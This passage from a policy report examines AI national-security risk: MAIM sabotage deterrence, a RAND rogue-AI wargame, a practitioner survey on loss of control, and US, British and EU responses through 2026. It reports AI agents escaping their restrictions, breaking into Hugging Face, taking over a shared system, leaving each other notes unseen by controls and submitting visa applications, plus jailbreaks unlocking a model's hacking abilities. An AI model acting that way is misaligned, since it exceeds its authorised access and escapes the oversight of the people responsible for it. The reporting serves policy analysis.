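The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to act first rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The AI case is harder in one respect, because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to respond.

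A simple inequality, which does not come from *Superintelligence Strategy*, shows when a state would gain from sabotage. Let p be the chance of the outcome it fears, L the loss if that happens, c the direct cost of sabotage, q the chance that sabotage escalates into war, and E the loss from that war. If sabotage is certain to prevent the feared outcome, it pays when

pL > c + qE

Suppose p = 0.3, L = 100, c = 2 and E = 200, so that war would be twice as bad as the feared outcome. If the chance of escalation, q, is 0.1, sabotage avoids an expected loss of 30 and creates an expected loss of 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 22, so it is worthwhile. If q is 0.2, the expected loss from sabotage rises to 42 and it is no longer worthwhile. The decision changes at q = 0.14, and nobody can estimate the chance of war between nuclear powers that precisely.

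The estimate of p matters just as much. With q at 0.1, sabotage is worthwhile only if p is above 0.22. A leader whose intelligence service puts p between 10 and 40 percent could justify either choice.

### Whether anyone would see the danger coming

A state has to know what its rival is doing before it can decide to sabotage the rival's AI project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. Large data centres are easy to find, but a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the computers inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

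Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects are easy to spy on because their hardware costs billions of dollars and fills buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and because security at most labs is lax. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, a critic they cite, thinks it could take days or weeks.

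Estimating a company's AI progress would probably be difficult even for a very good spy. The METR researchers who recently studied progress inside Anthropic had the company's cooperation and still produced a wide range of estimates. A foreign intelligence service would work from stolen documents and intercepted messages, and would have to worry that some were fake.

Better security would make such spying harder still, but weak security could let criminals and terrorists steal a model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM largely needs projects secure enough to prevent such theft, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down American labs would therefore weaken MAIM, the arrangement Hendrycks and his co-authors want, so governments can't fully adopt both.

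### Where to draw the line

States also need some idea of what will provoke an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that it has trouble meeting most of them, starting with the need for a red line that others can monitor.

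AI research becomes automated gradually. A company might let models write code, then choose experiments, then run whole projects, without any single step seeming to justify a war. MIRI compares this to salami slicing, in which an aggressor takes a little at a time. A general improvement in programming can also bring a model closer to automating AI research, even if nobody intended it. Developers often can't predict how capable their next model will be.

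Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Courts also enforce vague terms like "reasonable". States could begin with a rough line and clarify it through talks or small acts of sabotage that signal displeasure.

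This answers the complaint about vagueness well, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Everyone notices if the power goes out across half of America, even if nobody agreed beforehand on how large a blackout would count. But an AI company can automate its research without anything visible happening. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other countries could monitor these more easily, but the earlier line would mean giving up some useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

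MIRI also notes a circularity in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, so it needs some of the information from inspections before its threat will work. It could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, such as a rival's ports, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail between great powers.

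### Delay, defiance and war

Sabotage might not stop a determined country. MIRI notes that developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one if someone corrupts the current version. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them.

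If sabotage only halves the chance of the feared outcome, its expected benefit in the earlier example falls from 30 to 15. That is less than the expected harm of 22 at the lower risk of escalation. With those numbers, sabotage would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the danger to be worthwhile.

Expecting sabotage may not persuade a rival to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Even if sabotage would stop nine projects in ten, a country that stopped voluntarily would give up a one in ten chance of winning. Stopping becomes the better choice only if continuing also risks some further loss, such as wasted money or a wider conflict.

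Hendrycks and Khoja think the policy would be useful even against a country that refused to stop. The country would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods of development to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least learn how far it was prepared to go. These benefits are much smaller than preventing a bid for dominance, and a country that hardens its data centres also becomes more difficult to stop later.

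The gravest objection is that sabotage could start a war. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. A false alarm could then start the war that the policy was supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it may be hard to establish who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because sabotage that nobody can trace still stops a project. But a country that doesn't know who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

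They also argue that critics blame MAIM for risks that come from the race itself. A country that fears domination may attack with or without a written theory of deterrence, and agreed warnings could make an attack less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports them, finding that the risk of escalation rises under both deterrence and an unrestricted race.

The inequality can include this. If the chance of war is 0.2 with sabotage but would have been 0.1 without it, sabotage adds only 0.1, and with the other numbers unchanged it becomes the better choice. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how dangerous an unrestricted race would be. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that one side could suddenly gain overwhelming power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a scientific discovery and its use in factories or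 armies. If he is right, striking first may never be better than waiting.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence about AI, continued investment to keep the United States from falling far behind, and above all protection of society against attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to be able to survive a crisis without having to win the race or slow it down. Both proposals call for extensive state action, but most of it would also help against criminals, a rogue AI or an ordinary power failure. Sabotaging a foreign data centre would help against these only if the source of the problem were there.

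### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025, RAND ran an exercise to find out what officials might do if AI agents were already attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour scenario, called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

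In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives were unknown, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

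The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined the right response a week later.

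Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines and cut off vulnerable infrastructure, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and ran them. Once they knew about the rogue AI, they wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous robots, but others feared this would wreck machines the country needed.

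They agreed more readily on what a government should prepare, including quicker analysis of AI attacks, backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing. Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because its designers decided that the agents would escape and spread. It is also unsurprising that people facing an imaginary disaster wished they had prepared for it. But the exercise does show fairly well how much depends on identifying the attacker, and the events of July 2026 support that finding. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the exercise, the players knew after a week who was behind a far larger attack that might have come from anywhere.

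### What security practitioners think

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked 111 people with experience in national security, AI or related fields about these dangers (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three AI threats for 72 percent of respondents, more than any other threat. Automated disinformation came second.

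They also worried about loss of control. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, a wide disagreement among people who mostly work on AI policy. Twenty-six percent thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to notice that a system had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Another 48 percent said this depended entirely on how people had set the system up.

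Only about a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. Many of them must therefore expect that people could lose control of an AI system without a catastrophe. This distinction is reasonable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably operated outside human control for several days and caused limited harm.

In the survey, 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. Some of them may have given the same number for both, which would mean they found the risk just acceptable. Even so, many respondents evidently find a risk of less than 10 percent too high. This fits how security officials plan for other disasters, and it helps explain why the argument for state action can persuade people who don't expect a catastrophe.

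The survey's respondents don't represent soldiers and diplomats in general, because more than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer over 70 questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey. But the survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in, so that news can't have raised anyone's estimate.

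### Are companies and ordinary law too slow?

Strategists who argue for security powers also have to show that companies, markets and ordinary law would not prevent the harm in time. Competition gives companies a reason to take risks, and they may not have to pay for all the damage they cause. A court can order a company to compensate its victims, but only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for all the damage from a pandemic. Lawsuits also take years, while the July agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems within hours.

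Practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shared some of these concerns. They thought the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats were slow responses, inadequate legal frameworks and poor coordination, more than a lack of technology. They also said no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning that people were losing control of an AI system.

Yet these are largely complaints about government, and a security response would help only if governments did better than the companies. The RAND players noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies and that officials might need those companies even to understand an attack. Generous and colleagues say the US national security agencies can make little use of the most powerful models, partly because they lack the computers and procurement is slow. Mitre told the Senate that one challenge was that government wasn't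 developing the technology. If officials took charge now, they would depend on much the same people as today.

Companies have also acted without being ordered to. Hugging Face locked out its attackers two days after they got into its servers, before it knew who they were. OpenAI shelved a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, and Anthropic has banned people who used its models for hacking and dangerous biology. These cases don't show that companies would catch the next problem. OpenAI's staff had decided in June that they didn't need to stop a run in which agents had taken over a shared system. People outside the company could not have known about that decision or overruled it.

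Ordinary law can prevent harm without waiting for lawsuits. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. Both rules operate under normal legislation, with a right to go to court. A government could require similar testing of AI models without secrecy or emergency powers. The tests would have to cover models that companies use only internally, since the research model behind most of the July attack was never intended for sale. Regulators would also need enough expertise to judge the results, and new models may arrive faster than regulators can assess them.

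The time available to act depends on whether AI advances gradually, as in Mazarr's account, or leaps suddenly, as in Hendrycks and Khoja's. On a gradual path, smaller accidents and attacks would come first, and companies, insurers and legislators could learn from them. If AI research speeds up sharply, there may be few such warnings before a serious accident or attack.

Some jobs belong to the state however fast AI develops. A company can't negotiate with Beijing during a crisis, spy on a foreign AI project or decide whether a cyberattack was an act of war. The claim that private action won't be enough is plainly true for these jobs, but much less certain for testing models and supervising the people who build them, which ordinary regulators might do if legislators gave them the authority and staff.

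## What has the United States done?

The US government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate rather than ordering them to. Under President Trump, it has paid most attention to cyberattack and much less to biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control became prominent in his policy only in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents escaped their restrictions at several companies. The most forceful measure so far was an order in June that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days. It came ten days after Trump signed a document disclaiming any plan to license AI models.

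### From Biden's order to the Genesis Mission

All three dangers appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order singled out large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Companies developing such models had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. This requirement was binding because Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence.

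In October 2024, Biden followed it with a national security memorandum, which directed government agencies but placed no duties on companies. Its full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists American leadership first, the use of AI for national security second, and safety third. The memorandum told agencies to test frontier models for all three dangers if the developers agreed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, was to run classified tests of the models' hacking ability.

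Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan, published that July, presented winning the AI race as "a national security and economic imperative", in the words of GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The plan recommended testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and requiring federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. But these were only recommendations, and most of the plan was about building AI faster.

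The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025) described a "race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort needed, in urgency and scale, to the Manhattan Project, which secretly built the first atomic bombs. The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up research by combining the computers and data of the national laboratories with AI, not to build a weapon. The order binds only the government, and the threat it addresses is defeat by a rival, not misuse or loss of control.

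### A classified test and up to 30 days' access

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but called it off. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that he said he didn't want to endanger America's lead in AI. The White House had already invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical version of the order on 2 June.

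The main change concerned how long the government could examine a model before others received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that works like this:

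1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting White House officials and the cyber defence agency CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
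4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners then have exclusive access for a month, officials could first see the model two months before its general release.

Developers don't have to do any of this. The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers who decline may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but notes that it builds substantial institutions.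 A later president could make taking part compulsory without creating the tests from scratch, though this would probably need a law.

The rest of the order does bind federal agencies. CISA had 30 days to issue compulsory directives on defending civilian government networks. Agencies also had to set up a clearinghouse with companies to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches to distribute first. This should help with patching, the weak point of AI-assisted defence. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are among those that should get better tools under the order, but it is less certain that they will. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order came with no new money, and that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, hadn't specifically requested any for it.

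The process for frontier models has two larger gaps. First, the threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall below it. Second, government access is tied to a planned release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so nothing in the process would have prompted the company to show it to anyone, though it could have volunteered to.

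Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test and avoids telling attackers what the government fears most. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Days after the signing, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The Congressional Research Service says that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

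It also describes a shift since Biden's order from AI safety, such as whether models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattack. That is broadly right, but a presidential memorandum of 5 June also touched on control. It directed the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum binds the agencies that use AI and does not cover what a company does with an unreleased model in its own data centre.

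### Export controls, from chips to chatbots

The government has long used binding export controls to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons. The Commerce Department can privately inform an American company that it needs a licence for sales that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). These controls restrict hardware to counter foreign states' weapons programmes, and they do little about a lone attacker who gets advice from an American chatbot.

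Trump's officials loosened some of these rules. In May 2025, they announced they would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which had extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. They said it "would have stifled American innovation". Prosecutors have continued to enforce other controls. In March 2026, they unsealed an indictment of three people accused of conspiring to divert powerful American-assembled servers to China.

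The Commerce Department then used an is-informed letter against an AI model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Three days later, it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either one, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter didn't order Anthropic to cut off American customers, but the company couldn't quickly separate them from foreign users, so it turned both models off for everybody.

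The administration cited national security. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. The administration and Anthropic appear to disagree about how serious the problem was. Press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describe an American company warning senior officials about a method that unlocked the models' full hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

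Both accounts could be accurate. A technique that exposes only minor flaws in a demonstration might expose worse ones when skilled people use it, and officials had reason to worry before anyone had shown this. But the letter wasn't public, so neither customers nor rival developers could tell what model behavior would lead to such a letter.

The legal basis was also new. Customers use these models over the internet, while the models stay on the company's computers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to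 every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, the department exempted a group of trusted partners, and more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. At the same time, and perhaps in exchange, Anthropic promised to let the government test its future models before release and to share more information. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* also proposes a common scale for jailbreak severity, which would help companies and officials tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. According to Anthropic, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's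 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, CAISI's researchers described its new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong".

The Commerce Department's letter did not break the promise in the order of 2 June. The order says only that one of its own sections doesn't authorise licensing, and another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. But the letter did change what "voluntary" meant in practice, because a developer that has just seen a rival lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to cooperate. On 26 June, another AI developer said that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. This was very close to the process in the order, which wasn't due to be ready for another five weeks.

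### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, because the two had already disagreed over military work. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence contracts. Bove reports that the Pentagon did this on national security grounds, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

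None of the three dangers explains this designation. The government's complaint was that a company would not supply what the armed forces wanted, and such a refusal does not make a cyberattack or a rogue agent more likely. A defence ministry can reasonably worry that a supplier might withhold its product in a war, but the government could have addressed this by buying from another company. The designation also affects the company's business with other contractors.

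It is unclear whether the quarrel influenced the June letter. The timing gives reason to suspect that it did, as does the fact that the first such letter went to the only large American developer in open dispute with the Pentagon. But another developer accepted a staged release two weeks later, which suggests that officials' concern about hacking wasn't limited to Anthropic.

### Six companies sign an accord

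By September, several companies had disclosed that their agents had attacked real organisations. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is the first of Trump's measures to cover all three dangers in private companies' models. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) sets out its four layers:

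- Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems nobody meant them to enter.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that does its own check.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others.

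The accord covers training, so it applies to models like the one behind the July attack, which the June order probably would not have covered. But the auditor checks whether controls work as intended. A company could pass with a control that meets this test but doesn't detect agents leaving each other notes.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Arnold & Porter suggest the accord could gain some legal force indirectly if regulators treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, customers write the four layers into contracts, or courts come to see them as ordinary care. The signatories also left open turning the steps into law "over time".

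On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, confirms that the new term covers the same technology as the old one. The order governs the words officials use and addresses none of the three dangers. The newspaper describes it as an attempt to improve AI's public image, and mentions a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, existing AI laws might cover more systems or fewer.

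### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter, but Trump told the group to keep America in the lead.

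The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the group commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to examine three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These closely match the dangers of cyberattack, weapons misuse and AI self-preservation. Loss of control is thus a separate item on the federal agenda again, though so far only as a subject of study.

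The group's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

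The language is stern, but the first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules, and the leaders named no penalty. Their leverage comes from powers they hold elsewhere. Ferguson's commission can sue companies, and Michael's department buys the companies' products. A reporting system also depends on companies knowing what their models have done. OpenAI took nine days to find out in July, so even a strict duty to report immediately would have produced no report until then.

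The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six functions for the task force: organising criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeping investigations from interfering with each other, recommending priorities, working with Clayton's group, taking over an earlier AI task force, and writing guidance on prosecutions and corporate compliance. Its main targets are foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes.

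The task force creates no new duties for companies, but the laws it enforces are binding. Trump had already told the attorney general in June to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Prosecution is the ordinary remedy for misuse, but it is little help when an agent attacks a company without being told to, unless prosecutors can show that its developer broke the law.

The unit absorbed an earlier task force, which the Justice Department had created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that it considered harmful to American dominance in AI. A month before that task force was created, Trump had signed an order meant to protect AI companies from state rules that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls costly and inconsistent. The unit now both prosecutes the misuse of AI and opposes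 some state laws regulating AI.

### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December, members of Clayton's group met with the six companies to decide how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls to keep models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date.

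The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably audit against. That order may be reasonable, because an auditor hired early can point out weak standards before a company adopts them. A more serious weakness is that each company chooses its own auditor, and its own board receives the results. Financial auditing has a similar conflict of interest, but the law sets the accounting rules and punishes false reports. The White House statement mentions neither a common test nor a penalty for missing a deadline.

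At the same meeting, officials and companies discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords and bank transfers. They repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

### The lead over China

Trump and his officials defend this light touch by arguing that losing the lead in AI would be worse than the risks of keeping it. The June order says that the United States leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance said that the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump has gone further, repeatedly calling warnings about AI a "hoax" and blaming them on "negative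 forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for cyberattacks. American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and attackers already use Chinese models that have few safeguards. If the best models are American, hospitals and utilities in the United States can use them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. A long delay before release would also slow those defenders.

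Critics object that voluntary measures don't cover developers that decline to take part. Levi and colleagues mention some commentators who find the June order inadequate to the threat and others who fear it will lead to heavier regulation. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should require tests before release, as some bills already propose. Only a law could give such a requirement a secure legal basis, and it could apply to every developer, including those that never signed the accord.

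Just Security argues instead that a government without general rules has to improvise. The Fable 5 episode supports this. Officials who had promised not to burden companies used a letter to take a leading American model away from American customers, and they didn't publish their reasons. A published standard and a routine test might have done the company less harm. Examining a finished model for 30 days also does little to slow the training of the next one, so testing conflicts less with staying ahead than Trump's remark in May implied.

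The argument for developing AI faster is weakest when the risk is loss of control. A lead over China might help the United States deter a Chinese attack or recover from one, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and Hugging Face does much of its business in America. If the United States had been further ahead, the company would have been running more capable agents behind the same defences.

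## How have other governments and international bodies responded?

Governments outside the United States worry about much the same dangers but deal with them through different institutions. Britain has a skilled testing body that can't give companies orders, while the European Union can, under a law about selling products. China's official documents describe AI escaping human control in stark terms, though mostly in guidance. Australia began planning compulsory rules after an OpenAI agent got into a government website. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but haven't publicly defined what counts as one.

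### Britain's testing agency

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

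AISI kept working on loss of control after its change of name. It published its RepliBench tests two months afterwards, and later that year began funding outside research on alignment. The subjects it dropped were mainly ones that few security officials would have considered their responsibility.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a security service. It has no legal right to examine a model and can't block a release. Companies give it access by agreement, often before a model goes on sale. This arrangement has produced some of the best public evidence on AI hacking, and engineers may speak more freely to testers who can't fine them, but a company with something to hide can withhold its model.

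Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won but still hasn't introduced a frontier AI bill, so although the British government knows more about these models than most governments do, it has little power to act on that knowledge.

### Europe's market law

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for selling AI in the European single market, much as other EU laws do for machinery or toys. National security remains the responsibility of member states, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers all three dangers through a category called "systemic risk".

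The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as the risk that the most capable general-purpose models will have large effects, which can spread at scale, on the EU market, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in the Act's preamble include easier weapons development, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Companies that sign a July 2025 code of practice must assess every model in this most capable class for cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

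The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, at 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. With 8 trillion tokens, it would fall below it, at 0.96 × 10²⁵. The rule is easy to apply, but it measures the size of the training run, not the danger. The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but a specialised biology model might not count as general-purpose, in which case the rule would not cover it.

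Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

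The American letter that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline relied on a new and disputed reading of export law. The European Commission could remove a model from the European market under a published law that Parliament and the member states had debated, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The European process is slower, but companies can find out beforehand what the law requires.

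Like the American order of June 2026, the law mostly applies once a model is released, and it exempts earlier research and testing. Signatories to the code are also expected to assess risks during development, but a law about products is hard to apply to a research model that nobody plans to sell.

### China's frameworks and emergency plans

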